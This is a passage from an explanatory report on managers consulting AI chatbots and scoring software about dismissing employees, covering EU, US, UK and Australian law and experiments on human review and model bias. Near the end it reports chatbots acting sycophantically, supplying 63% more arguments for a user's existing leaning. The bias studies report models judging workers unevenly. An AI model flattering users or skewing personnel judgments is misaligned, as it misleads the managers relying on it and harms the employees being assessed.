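A manager who dismisses someone on Claude's advice therefore has to disclose the AI's part, even if a careful review takes the decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR and California's privacy regulations. But the employee can't easily enforce a policy between Anthropic and its user. Anthropic can warn users or cut off their access, but it is unlikely to notice that a manager didn't disclose the AI's part, because it sees the chat and not the dismissal meeting.

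Some questions may break the rules regardless of human review. OpenAI bans evaluating people based on their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data" and inferring their emotions at work. Asking whether an employee has a difficult personality may therefore be banned, though a question about missed deadlines is probably acceptable. Microsoft's code bans "predictive profiling" that would lead to unfavorable treatment. This could cover asking which employees are likely to underperform next year.

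### How the companies advertise their chatbots

OpenAI promotes ChatGPT for some of the work that the AI Act lists. Its *ChatGPT for managers* (2026) suggests using ChatGPT for performance review drafts and recommendation memos, but cautions that it doesn't replace the manager's judgment. OpenAI's older page of sample prompts, *ChatGPT for managers* (2025), includes one for analyzing each team member's tasks and completion times to find who is "overburdened or underutilized." Anthropic's *Human Resources* describes a Claude plugin that can draft a review summary from an employee's goals and feedback.

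Although none of these examples is about whether to dismiss someone, the Act lists monitoring and evaluating workers separately, and using completion times to work out who is underused comes close to that. A policy that requires human review doesn't exclude the use, because human review doesn't change a system's class. Under the Commission's draft, ChatGPT and Claude would therefore probably be high-risk once the rules apply in December 2027, unless the companies change their materials first.

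Microsoft comes closer to excluding such uses. In its application card for Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft (2026) tells users to avoid uses that could have a consequential impact on someone's access to employment or its terms. But the card also refers business customers to the code of conduct, which allows such uses with human oversight. A regulator could reasonably doubt that Microsoft has excluded them consistently.

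Critics could object that this approach would subject an entire chatbot to rules written for a few of its uses. Providers might respond by stating throughout their materials that the chatbot is not intended for personnel decisions, which would make Article 25 more important for employers.

### When an employer takes on a provider's duties

Under Article 25 of the Act, an employer can acquire a provider's duties in three ways, as the European Commission summarizes them:

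- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system already on the market
- substantially modifying such a system so that it remains high-risk
- modifying the intended purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk

The third applies only if the chatbot wasn't already high-risk. If the provider's materials allow personnel decisions, an employer that uses the chatbot for them is an ordinary deployer. If the provider has properly excluded those decisions, the employer may become the provider. The employer would then need technical documentation and a design for human oversight, although another company built the model and may not share the details.

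Modifying a system's intended purpose has two plausible readings. On the narrower one, a manager's question doesn't modify the purpose, because it doesn't alter the provider's materials that define it. The Act's separate concept of foreseeable misuse supports this reading, since the concept would have little point if every misuse gave the system a new purpose.

On the broader reading, Article 25 applies if an employer regularly uses the chatbot for personnel decisions. An employer decides what the system is for when HR tells every manager to put disciplinary cases through it, or sets up a "disciplinary adviser" with the company handbook and standing instructions. Otherwise, an employer could build its own dismissal tool from a general subscription and avoid the duties of a vendor selling the same tool.

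The narrower reading is more convincing when a manager asks a single question, and the broader one is more convincing for the disciplinary adviser. A company is harder to classify if its managers often consult a chatbot with HR's knowledge but without being told to. The word "modify" suggests a deliberate act, which favors the employer, though a regulator might treat a training slide or a shared prompt as such an act. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

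If the provider has excluded personnel use and the employer hasn't modified the purpose, the chatbot isn't high-risk. The employee in Case C then has no right to an explanation under the Act, even if the advice decided the outcome.

### Chatbots under US law

Colorado's SB 26-189 has an exclusion for chatbots, set out in the Colorado General Assembly's text of the act. It covers technology that answers questions, makes recommendations or generates other content in natural language, provided that:

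- the technology "is not contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision
- an acceptable-use policy prohibits using its content in such a decision

This is stricter than the exclusion in the Colorado General Assembly's *Colorado 2024 SB205 Second Reading Amendment L 003* (2024), which required only a policy against discriminatory or harmful content.

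Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), a guide by legal practitioners, says common uses of ChatGPT and Claude fall outside Colorado's act unless someone specifically uses them for covered decisions. That is right for everyday tasks, because most of the act's duties arise only when the output materially influences such a decision. But the act's exclusion may not cover either product, because it requires a policy that prohibits using the output in consequential decisions, and OpenAI and Anthropic allow employment uses with human review.

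An employer might try to meet that condition with its own policy, since the act doesn't specify whose policy counts. But the employer would still have trouble with the other condition in Case C. A manager who uploads a file and asks whether to dismiss someone intends to use the answer in that decision, and "a person" seems broad enough to include the manager. If the phrase meant only vendors and employers, a company with a written ban would owe the employee no notice even when a manager ignored the ban.

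If the exclusion doesn't apply, a Colorado employer must describe the chatbot's role to the dismissed employee, possibly with little help from the provider. Developers must give employers documentation only for uses they marketed, configured, sold or licensed the technology for. The act therefore limits some of the detail an employee can request to what the developer has given the employer.

The main California tests depend on how the manager used the chatbot's answer, not on the vendor's usage policy. Under SB 947, it also matters whether the answer counts as "simplified output."

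### What the employer and employee can't see

There are no good figures on how often managers consult chatbots without permission. The Resume Builder poll doesn't show whether the managers who relied on ChatGPT used a company account or their own.

If the manager uses a personal account, HR has no log of the exchange. Legal duties to keep records help little, because HR can't keep a conversation it never received. Others may never learn of the exchange unless a court orders the manager to disclose it. The lack of a log can also hurt the employer, because a record of the manager questioning the chatbot's first answer and checking it against the file would be useful evidence of human involvement.

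The employee is unlikely to receive any notice either. If the manager doesn't mention the chatbot, HR has no reason to send the notice that SB 947 requires or the letter that Colorado requires after an adverse decision.

A manager who uploads a personnel file to a personal account may also disclose sick notes, salary details and complaints from colleagues. An outside company then holds the data, perhaps without any agreement with the employer on how to handle it. OpenAI's policy bans attempts to "profile, or distribute individuals' private or sensitive information without their authorization," so the upload may break the provider's rules too. If the employee later requests a copy of their data, the employer will search its own systems and miss the chat.

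Even with a complete log, the advice may rest on one person's account. In one of OpenAI's sample prompts, the manager describes the behavior of a report who is "underperforming" and asks how to phrase feedback. In another, the manager describes a team's problems and asks for the likely causes and "what should I do next?" These prompts are mostly about coaching, where a one-sided answer does limited harm. Relying on one account is much riskier for a dismissal. A manager might write that an employee ignores instructions, when the employee would say that two supervisors had given conflicting ones. The chatbot can ask for the employee's side, but the manager will answer. A tendency to flatter the user would make this worse.

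### Company rules and technical controls

Employers can block some of these questions on their own systems. Office 365 IT Pros' *Blocking Microsoft 365 Copilot Making Inferences in Teams Meetings* (2024) describes a setting that makes Copilot in Teams decline questions about a participant's performance, emotions or personal traits. In a test reported in the article, Copilot refused to tell a restricted user whether someone in the meeting was happy but answered the same question from an unrestricted user. Administrators choose whom to restrict and could include every manager. But the setting was off by default, and it covers Teams meetings, so a manager could still paste the transcript into another chatbot.

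Other controls look for sensitive data. According to Collab365's *Microsoft blocks sensitive data from Copilot prompts with new tool*, Microsoft's Purview software can scan Copilot prompts and stop those containing personal or financial details. The scan starts in a simulation mode that blocks nothing, and Microsoft has told administrators in a notice that they need to create a new policy for it. Such a filter may catch a file containing a bank account number but find nothing sensitive in "Should I fire Sam for missing three deadlines?"

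Microsoft also offers administrators metrics that sort employees' prompts into common types of intent. These could give HR a rough idea of what staff use Copilot for, but they don't record the advice given on a particular dismissal.

These controls apply to Microsoft's own tools, and a manager can avoid them by opening ChatGPT on a personal phone. Managers can get around a company-wide ban the same way, and those who do have a reason to hide it. An employer can instead provide an approved tool, as JPMorgan Chase has done for year-end reviews. The employer can then require managers to write down their own view before using it, include the employee's explanation in the prompt, and save the exchange in the personnel file.

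Approving a chatbot carries some legal risk, because the more an employer organizes its use for dismissals, the stronger the argument that the employer has given the system a new purpose under Article 25. A ban helps the employer argue that it did not change the system's purpose, and may support its case for Colorado's exclusion. An employer worried about this risk could approve the chatbot for policy questions and for editing finished reviews, as in Cases A and B, and require managers to take any question about warning or dismissing a particular person to HR.

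## Employment law that applies whatever part the AI played

A dismissal can be unlawful even if no AI law covers the advice behind it. The employer may have acted for an illegal reason, put a protected group at a disadvantage or followed an unfair procedure. The employer is responsible whether the manager copied a chatbot's recommendation or barely read it. How well the law protects the employee depends mainly on the country. Most US employers may dismiss someone for a poor reason as long as it isn't illegal, while British and Australian employers usually need a fair reason and a fair procedure.

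### The biased supervisors at Proctor Hospital

The closest US precedent for AI advice is a case about the influence of two human supervisors. Vincent Staub, an army reservist, worked as a technician at Proctor Hospital until it fired him in 2004. He argued that two supervisors were hostile to his military service and had influenced Buck, the executive who made the decision. He didn't accuse Buck of that hostility. A jury found the hospital liable, but an appeal court overturned the verdict because Buck had relied on more than the supervisors' advice, according to the case summary on FindLaw.

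The U.S. Supreme Court (2011) reversed the appeal court. An employer can be liable for an unbiased person's decision if:

- a supervisor did something out of unlawful bias, such as making an accusation
- the supervisor intended it to cause a dismissal or other adverse decision, or believed that this was practically certain to follow
- it was a proximate cause of the decision, meaning that the connection wasn't too remote

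The hospital also argued that a decision-maker's own investigation should protect the employer. Proskauer's *The Take-Aways from the Supreme Court's Cat's Paw Decision* explains that the Court rejected this as a general rule. An investigation protects the employer if it leads to dismissal for reasons unrelated to the biased act, but it may not if the investigator takes the biased report into account without establishing that the dismissal was justified apart from it.

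Staub sued under a law that protects military service, but courts use the same approach under Title VII, the main federal ban on job discrimination.

### Can software take the supervisor's place?

The *Staub* rule, read literally, can't apply when the adviser is software. A chatbot has no hostility or intent, so two of the three elements are missing however much it influenced the manager. If a model has picked up a bias from its training data and recommends harsher sanctions for one group, an employee in that group needs a different legal theory.

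The rule still applies when a person's bias passes through the software. Suppose a supervisor who resents an employee's reserve duty uploads three complaints, leaves out two good reviews and sends the chatbot's recommendation to HR, which dismisses the employee. The selective upload is the biased act, and the supervisor meant it to end in dismissal. The employer could argue that the chatbot's answer broke the causal link between the upload and the dismissal, but Buck's judgment didn't break the link in Staub's case, and a chatbot working from a slanted file is less likely to detect the problem than Buck was.

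Intent is harder to prove when the bias was in a rating given months before the dismissal. A supervisor may give someone a low rating out of prejudice without thinking about dismissal, and software may later use the rating to put that person in the bottom 5%. The employee has a good argument for intent if the supervisor knew that low ratings led straight to the dismissal list, but a much weaker one if the rating was one of a dozen inputs.

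### Disparate impact

Disparate impact law covers neutral practices that disadvantage a protected group, even if the employer had no discriminatory motive. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, sets out the three steps of a case. First, the employee identifies a specific practice with a statistically significant effect on the group. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Even so, the employee can win by pointing to an alternative that the employer refused to adopt and that would meet the employer's needs without the same effect.

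Case D, in which software flags the lowest-scoring 5% of 2,000 employees, suits this kind of claim. Suppose 400 of the employees are Black, and the software flags 40 of them and 60 of the other 1,600. A list drawn at random would include about 20 Black employees, with a standard deviation of about 3.9. Forty is roughly five standard deviations above that, and US courts have generally treated a gap of more than two or three as significant. The employer would have to show that the score measures something the job requires. If customer ratings caused the gap, an employee might reply that the company could drop them from the score and still identify poor work.

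Case C, in which a manager asks a chatbot about one employee, produces no such figures. To compile them, the employee would need records of many similar consultations, and each manager will have written a different prompt.

The federal government has turned against this theory. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal job discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. The EEOC's 2023 guidance, which warned employers that they could be liable for the disparate impact of AI hiring tools, is no longer on the agency's website, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Emerging Liability for AI-Driven Hiring Tools*.

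The order doesn't repeal any statute, so employees can still sue, and states such as Illinois and California have their own discrimination rules that cover AI. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the EEOC had never started a lawsuit over an employer's use of AI, though it did support a private plaintiff. The larger loss is probably the agency's ability to investigate, because a dismissed employee rarely has 2,000 colleagues' scores or the money for a statistician.

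### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, the private plaintiff whom the EEOC supported, sued the HR software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against job applicants by race, age and disability. Four others over 40 joined him, saying they had applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and employers had rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

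In that May 2025 order, the court provisionally let the age claim proceed on behalf of a group. It accepted that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a unified policy of using Workday's system to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants." More than 15,000 people have since joined.

According to HR Dive, Workday then argued that federal age discrimination law doesn't protect applicants from disparate impact, citing two appeal courts that had agreed. Judge Rita Lin allowed the claims. In July 2026, the judge refused to let Workday appeal early, the latest ruling listed on Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. These rulings establish less than some headlines implied. Bussing points out in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* that a motion to dismiss tests only whether plaintiffs would have a claim if everything in their complaint were true.

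A June 2026 ruling has the clearest implications for vendors. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the court let claims under California's discrimination law go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools in the state. The judge also held that Workday's liability as the employers' agent doesn't depend on the employers' own liability, since California law makes an agent directly liable for its own part in regulated activities. A vendor whose software flags people for dismissal could face the same argument.

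On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to refuse to certify wider classes. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge," according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It also argues that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections and silence whether or not employers had switched on a disputed feature, which 112 had and nearly 500 had not. If that is right, it seriously weakens the claim that the software caused the rejections. No court has yet found that Workday's tools discriminated against anyone. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

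Some of the plaintiffs' difficulties would be smaller in a dismissal case. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the case, whereas in Case D the employer has a list of the people its software flagged. The employer would also be unlikely to succeed in arguing that age discrimination law excludes disparate impact, because the Supreme Court accepted such claims by existing employees in 2005. One plaintiff's theory about disability, that software can treat medical leave as a sign of illness, fits dismissal especially well because an attendance score could do this.

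Other parts of a dismissed employee's claim would be harder to prove. One company dismisses far fewer people than apply for jobs through Workday, so a real difference between groups may not be statistically significant. The manager also knows the employee and can usually cite other reasons for the dismissal.

### Houston's secret teacher scores

Public employees in the United States have an additional protection, which Houston's teachers used to challenge a score that nobody could check. From the 2011–12 to the 2015–16 school year, "value-added" scores, which estimate a teacher's effect on students' test results, were a significant part of evaluations that could lead to termination (Education Week, 2017). The district's policy came to allow dismissal for insufficient student growth "as reflected by value-added data," according to a case summary by the legal research service Midpage. The district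 had announced a goal of firing 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective (Courthouse News).

The software company SAS Institute calculated the scores and treated its method as a trade secret. Teachers received summary reports and lists of their students, but not the algorithm or the full data on other teachers. The district couldn't see how SAS reached the scores either, so even a principal who reviewed a dismissal carefully could not check the teacher's score.

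The local union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. In the *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith rejected their other constitutional claims but refused to dismiss the one about procedure. The US Constitution requires a public employer to follow a fair procedure before taking away a job the employee has a legal right to keep. The employer must explain its reasons in enough detail for the employee to show any mistakes in them, which a teacher couldn't do without access to the calculation. The scores also depended on one another, so correcting one teacher's data could change other teachers' results. The cut-off in Case D creates the same difficulty.

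The parties settled before trial, so the court never decided whether the district had actually violated the teachers' rights. The district agreed to restrict its use of the scores, set up a panel on teacher appraisal and pay $237,000 in legal costs, according to AFT, the national teachers' union. The ruling is a useful precedent for public employees with job security. It doesn't help people at private companies, who have no constitutional right to a fair procedure from their employer. (In Europe, private workers can seek similar information under data protection law, as the Uber and Ola drivers did.)

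### When the employer needs a fair reason

A private employer in Houston could have dismissed people based on the same secret scores without explanation. Employment in nearly every US state is at will, meaning an employer can generally dismiss someone without notice, a reason or a hearing. Contracts, union agreements and laws against discrimination and retaliation limit this power, but an employee dismissed because the software mixed up two people's records may have no claim.

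British employees can currently challenge a dismissal as unfair once they have worked for the employer for two years. From January 2027 they will need only six months, and the cap on compensation will end. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* predicts that this will add to an already long backlog of claims.

The Employment Tribunals ruling *Stuart Lambert v Roof Maker Ltd* (2026) applies the British rules to electronic evidence, though the case involved no AI. Lambert had repaired rooflights for a Leicester company since 2013. Vehicle trackers and CCTV suggested that he had claimed pay for a little over ten hours he hadn't worked. Lambert said that engineers who worked through their breaks added the time to their timesheets, and that his line manager had approved this. A director dismissed him for gross misconduct before asking the line manager whether this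 was true.

The employer had to show a potentially fair reason for dismissing Lambert, such as misconduct, and that it acted reasonably in dismissing him for it. In misconduct cases, tribunals use the Burchell test, which requires the employer to have genuinely believed that the employee was guilty, on reasonable grounds and after a reasonable investigation. Tribunals don't substitute their own decision for the employer's, because reasonable employers can disagree. In this case, the tribunal accepted that the director honestly believed Lambert was defrauding the company, but found that this belief was unreasonable and the investigation inadequate.

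The procedure was unfair too. The director had acted as both investigator and judge, the company hadn't given Lambert the CCTV evidence in advance, and the dismissal letter didn't explain the director's reasoning.

The trackers recorded when Lambert was working but not what his manager had allowed him to claim, and the tribunal didn't find that the trackers were wrong. California's SB 947 lets an employer corroborate an AI output using the data behind it. In Lambert's case, that check wouldn't have exposed the mistake and could easily have confirmed the accusation.

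The same rules can make a dismissal unfair in any of the four invented cases:

- Case A: If the chatbot wrongly says that three late arrivals justify dismissal, the manager can't use that answer as an excuse for a sanction no reasonable employer would choose.
- Case B: An edit that turns two missed deadlines into a habit can leave the employer relying on misconduct or poor performance that it can't prove.
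- Case C: The manager needs to investigate the employee's explanation, which the uploaded file may not contain.
- Case D: The employer would need evidence of poor work besides the ranking, and would normally have to give a warning and time to improve.

### Can a manager rely on AI to decide?

British tribunals do not seem to have ruled directly on whether basing a decision about an employee on AI output can make it unfair. The law firm Howard Kennedy, in *AI in employment procedures*, knew of no tribunal that had formally considered the question. It argues that an employee could challenge such a decision as unfair, partly because the employee had no say in the prompt, and a different prompt might have produced a different answer.

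Rhodes and Hornsey (2026), in *Generative AI and dismissal*, advise managers to use AI only after they have reached a decision, and then only to help draft the letter. They reason that AI can't form the genuine belief that the Burchell test requires, and that an AI summary which leaves out context may not provide reasonable grounds for it. The second reason is stronger, because AI's inability to form a belief hardly matters if the manager has read the evidence and formed one.

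Their advice is sensible for a cautious employer but probably stricter than the law. Managers have long worked from material that HR prepared. In the appeal ruling *Alom v Financial Conduct Authority*, the employee argued that HR's script for the disciplinary hearing proved the manager had prejudged the case. The claim failed because the tribunal had heard the manager's evidence and was entitled to accept that the decision was his alone and that he had considered what the employee said.

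The comparison has limits, because a script for a hearing is less influential than a recommendation to dismiss, and a tribunal can question an HR adviser about what they wrote and why. Still, the ruling suggests that a manager in Case C has a reasonable defense if they have read the file, heard the employee and can explain the decision, but not if they can only repeat the chatbot's summary. DAC Beachcroft makes a similar point about Ireland, where an employer must produce a decision-maker who can explain and defend the reasoning.

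### Australian rulings on ChatGPT letters

In the Australian rulings that involve ChatGPT so far, it was used to write letters. Australia's Fair Work Commission can compensate or reinstate an employee whose dismissal was "harsh, unjust or unreasonable." A genuine redundancy isn't unfair, but a redundancy doesn't count as genuine if the employer skipped a consultation that the industry's employment rules required.

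In *Lord v Millet Hospitality Geelong* (2025), the owner of a serviced apartment complex emailed a housekeeping supervisor that he had "made the difficult decision" to remove her position. He told the commission that English wasn't his first language and that ChatGPT, which he had used to write the email, might not have captured his meaning. HRD's *Owner used ChatGPT to draft redundancy notice and blamed language barrier* reports that the commissioner rejected this because the owner had repeatedly confirmed the decision in later emails and in his evidence. The business no longer needed the position, but the dismissal was unfair because the owner hadn't consulted her first. She received one week's pay, A$1,162, because a proper consultation would have taken about a week.

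*Dismissed by ChatGPT*, by the law firm CGLaw, advises employers to check AI drafts for unintended meanings. That is good advice, but in this case ChatGPT's email accurately stated the owner's decision, and better wording would not have given the employee a chance to influence it.

ChatGPT also generated a termination letter in a dispute between a legal assistant and Cornerstone Legal, a firm in Western Australia. The firm ended his employment in March 2024, saying he had abandoned his job (CCIWA's *ChatGPT at centre of unfair dismissal case*). According to HRD's *Internal miscommunication leads to alleged 'abandonment of employment'*, the central question was whether he had abandoned the job or the firm had dismissed him.

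*Worker on $155k wins unfair dismissal over AI* (Information Age, December 2026) describes the case of a contracts administrator at a crane company who was made redundant partly because, the company said, AI could do some of his work. He won almost A$18,000 because the company had in effect decided before its only meeting with him, which lasted at most half an hour, and could have given him another job. There is no suggestion that AI advised anyone to dismiss him, but the ruling is a warning to managers who ask a chatbot for a decision before speaking to the employee.

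### Must the employer hand over the chat?

The manager's prompts can be the best evidence of what the manager thought. For example, "Should I warn or dismiss?" suggests a more open mind than "write me a case for firing Sam". Rhodes and Hornsey expect British tribunals to treat prompts, uploaded files and outputs as documents that an employer may have to disclose if relevant, but they cite no ruling that ordered such disclosure.

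Lewis Silkin's *AI in the employment tribunal* (2025) predicts that overloaded tribunals will reject an employee's bare "Did you use ChatGPT?" as a fishing expedition. A narrow request linked to an issue in the case should be more likely to succeed, such as a request for the prompts behind an investigation report that cites a meeting that never happened. This favors employees who already have some sign of AI use, which many won't have.

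Two recent rulings outside employment law make it less likely that legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers, will keep a manager's exchange with a public chatbot private. Addleshaw Goddard reports that in *United States v Heppner* a court refused to protect material generated with a chatbot, partly because the user couldn't reasonably expect confidentiality. In a 2026 British case, the Upper Tribunal warned that uploading privileged material to an open AI tool effectively makes it public and can end the privilege, though it considered closed, secure systems less risky. A manager who pastes a lawyer's advice about a dismissal into a personal ChatGPT account may therefore make that advice available to the employee.

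Attorney-client privilege can still protect more formal work. In June 2026 the judge in Mobley's case ruled that it covered Workday's bias-testing data, so Workday didn't have to hand the data over. An employee might therefore obtain a manager's careless chat but not the company's tests for bias in the scoring software.

A Dutch employer searched the work laptop of a consultant on sick leave, found that he had discussed severance negotiations with ChatGPT, and dismissed him immediately. The court ruled that the chats didn't justify this and awarded him about £6,500, according to IBTimes UK's *Boss Checks Sick Worker's Laptop, Finds $55,000 ChatGPT Severance Chats* (2026). In *Alom*, by contrast, a search of the employee's work computer didn't make the dismissal unfair, because the employer hadn't used what it found to support the disciplinary charges.

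## Whether human review corrects bad AI advice

Most of these laws rely on a person to catch bad AI advice. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and a genuine review can take a dismissal outside the UK's rules on automated decisions and California's privacy regulations. Reviewers can follow a wrong output (automation bias) or reject a machine's advice even when it is better than their own judgment (algorithm aversion). A useful reviewer has to tell good advice from bad, which is harder than being generally trusting or suspicious.

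Most tests of whether human review corrects bad AI advice have been in hiring and lending. No published experiment seems to have tested whether managers notice when an AI recommendation to dismiss someone is wrong.

### HR professionals with a biased adviser

The most relevant large experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each HR professional chose one job applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing only the applicants' gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers, and the HR professionals earned more if the person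 they hired had solved more sums. The bankers made similar choices about loans.

About a third of the participants decided alone. The others saw grades from one of two AI systems. The "generic" system used all six characteristics and strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system ignored gender and nationality.

Even when the AI graded one applicant clearly higher, participants chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned more by always following the AI. They were also no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that participants showed algorithm aversion, not automation bias.

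The biased advice still affected the outcome. Participants who decided alone favored women. This preference disappeared with the fair system. Participants who used the generic system discriminated against women and Italians, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

These results weaken the case for judging human review by override rates. Even if an employer shows that its managers reject nearly half of a tool's recommendations, the tool's bias could still determine which group loses out.

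### When reviewers follow the advice closely

In an American experiment, people followed AI advice far more closely. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, gave 528 people four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Two of the qualified candidates were White, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Without AI, participants chose White and non-White candidates at similar rates. When simulated AI advice for a high-status job recommended only White or only non-White candidates, participants favored the recommended group about 90% of the time. Even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted toward them in some conditions.

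The study's design partly explains the large effect. The researchers made the four main candidates equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and the time limit left them little chance to find another reason to choose. The participants were also members of the public recruited online, and most had little or no experience of managing staff.

The choice of whom to dismiss is rarely a tie, but it is sometimes close to one. In Case D, where software flags the lowest-scoring 5% of 2,000 employees, the 100th employee from the bottom is flagged and the 101st is not, though there may be almost no difference between them. A manager can find something wrong with most people's work, so one who reviews only the 100 flagged employees may treat the faults as confirmation that the flags were correct.

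### Managers and unwelcome ratings

Managers may react differently when the advice is about an employee they have to keep working with. Lin, Cheng and Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that scored customer relationships. About 60% used the algorithm's rating when it was high, but about 42% did when it was low, according to UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*. Managers' reluctance to use low ratings was associated with concern about damaging their relationship with the employee, not with a belief that the algorithm was flawed.

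A manager's wish to preserve relationships with employees could protect some of them from low scores, whether or not the scores are wrong. This protection is probably stronger for employees the manager likes than for those the manager would be glad to lose. There may be no protection at all if a central HR office confirms the dismissals, because the reviewer there has no relationship with the employee to preserve.

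The few experiments that do involve dismissal or discipline measure something other than whether people catch errors:

- Maasland and Weißmüller (2022), in *Blame the Machine?*, asked 288 young professionals and graduate students in Germany whether they would delegate decisions to an algorithm. They were somewhat more willing to hand over dismissals than promotions, but this depended heavily on whether they had tested the algorithm first and how much they trusted it. Aversion to the algorithm outweighed the wish to avoid blame.
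- Corgnet, in *An Experimental Test of Algorithmic Dismissals*, found that workers in a laboratory reacted more negatively when a human boss fired them than when an algorithm did. The algorithm always dismissed the less productive of two workers, which may be easier to accept than a boss's free choice. An employee can also accept a score calmly because they don't know it is wrong.
- In MIT Sloan Management Review's *GenAI Tools and Decision-Making*, MBA students played Amazon managers whose delivery drivers weren't complying with a mandatory monitoring app. The article warns that generative AI may push managers back toward a style based on control.

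In a survey by ResumeTemplates.com, reported by HR Dive, 91% of managers who use AI said they would override a layoff recommendation they disagreed with. But 43% also said they at least occasionally let AI make layoff decisions unsupervised, and in those cases they have no opportunity to disagree. Among managers who were confident about the tool's layoff decisions, 80% left it unsupervised at least occasionally, compared with 52% of those who were only somewhat confident.

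### Bias in the advice itself

Human review matters less if the advice is good. To measure bias, researchers usually give a language model the same material several times, changing only a detail that suggests the person's gender, race or status. Most of these tests are about hiring, and few, if any, examine AI-written performance reviews.

Some results show bias against groups that employers have traditionally favored. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) describes a test of ten models on real, anonymized résumés from healthcare, finance and construction. Seven were biased against men in at least one industry, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o were biased against men in all three. The paper also notes conflicting findings and suggests that the direction of the bias may depend on how the researcher frames the task and on gendered language in the job description.

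An employee's dialect can affect a language model's judgments even when nobody mentions race. Hofmann and colleagues reported in Nature in 2024 that language models, including GPT-4, matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs than speakers of Standard American English. If a manager pastes an employee's messages into a chatbot and asks for an assessment, the model's input includes the employee's dialect along with the content.

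Rating finished work is more like a performance review than screening résumés is. *Prestige over merit* (2025), a study of AI in academic peer review, summarizes an experiment on more than 1,000 economics papers. The models could distinguish strong papers from weak ones, but they rated a paper higher when it carried the name of a leading male author or elite institution than when it was anonymous. An employee's reputation or job title might have a similar effect. *Prestige over merit* also cites evidence that telling a model to be fair often reduces bias only superficially.

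*BiasLab* measured the opinions that models express about workers in general. Ten models had to agree or disagree with paired statements in 12 languages, producing 43,200 responses. All ten favored female managers over male ones and older workers over younger ones. They rejected the claims they disfavored more strongly than they endorsed the opposite claims, so a manager's phrasing could affect how firm the answer sounds. A model that agrees with a general statement about older workers would not necessarily give a particular 60-year-old a higher rating.

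The measurements also depend on how researchers set up the audit. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) reports that the effects of these choices rival the demographic bias the audit is supposed to detect. An employer should therefore be wary when a vendor says its tool "passed a bias test", unless the test used the same kind of documents and questions that the employer's managers use.

### The same employee, a different answer

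A model can be very consistent on one task and unreliable on another. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, on three tasks with increasingly clear standards.

In the first task, the AI rated the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies. The researchers told it to give the lowest of five ratings to the worst 20%, but it gave that rating to only 0.2% when it rated them one at a time and 0.8% when it rated five at once. In the second task, it rated job applications that the researchers had generated at five levels of quality. With the same instructions and five applications at a time, it put close to 20% in each category.

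In the third, the AI rated workers who had typed out distorted text from images. It was given the number of images each worker got right on one of ten pages, along with the average and spread for all workers. Its ratings were almost perfectly consistent, with this information explaining 99% of their variation, compared with 27% for human raters given the same information.

A manager who asks an AI "How would you rate Sam?" may be told "meets expectations," while one who asks it to rank Sam against four colleagues may find Sam in last place. Neither answer is necessarily wrong, but a personnel file that contains only one of them makes the assessment look more certain than it is.

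A model's recommendation can depend on which other people are being compared. Valkanova (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, looked for a bias well known in human recruiters, in which adding another candidate changes the choice between the original two. If the same happens in layoffs, adding a third name could change which of two employees the model recommends keeping. There don't seem to be good figures on how often a chatbot changes its answer when a manager asks "warn or dismiss?" again.

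The models named in these studies, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5-mini, are no longer the newest. Newer models may be less biased or more consistent, but employers can't know that without test results. Andon Labs replayed its shop dismissal with other models, but tested only that one scenario.

### Does the chatbot just agree with the manager?

Chatbots tend toward sycophancy: they flatter users and support what users already seem to think. If a manager is leaning toward dismissing an employee, the chatbot may supply arguments for it.

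The best experiment on this is partly reassuring. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) gave 1,500 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot before making it. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. Yet participants who had started on opposite sides ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they had used the chatbot than if they had not. Conlon and Schwardmann also surveyed 249 researchers, 82% of whom had predicted that AI advice would push participants further apart.

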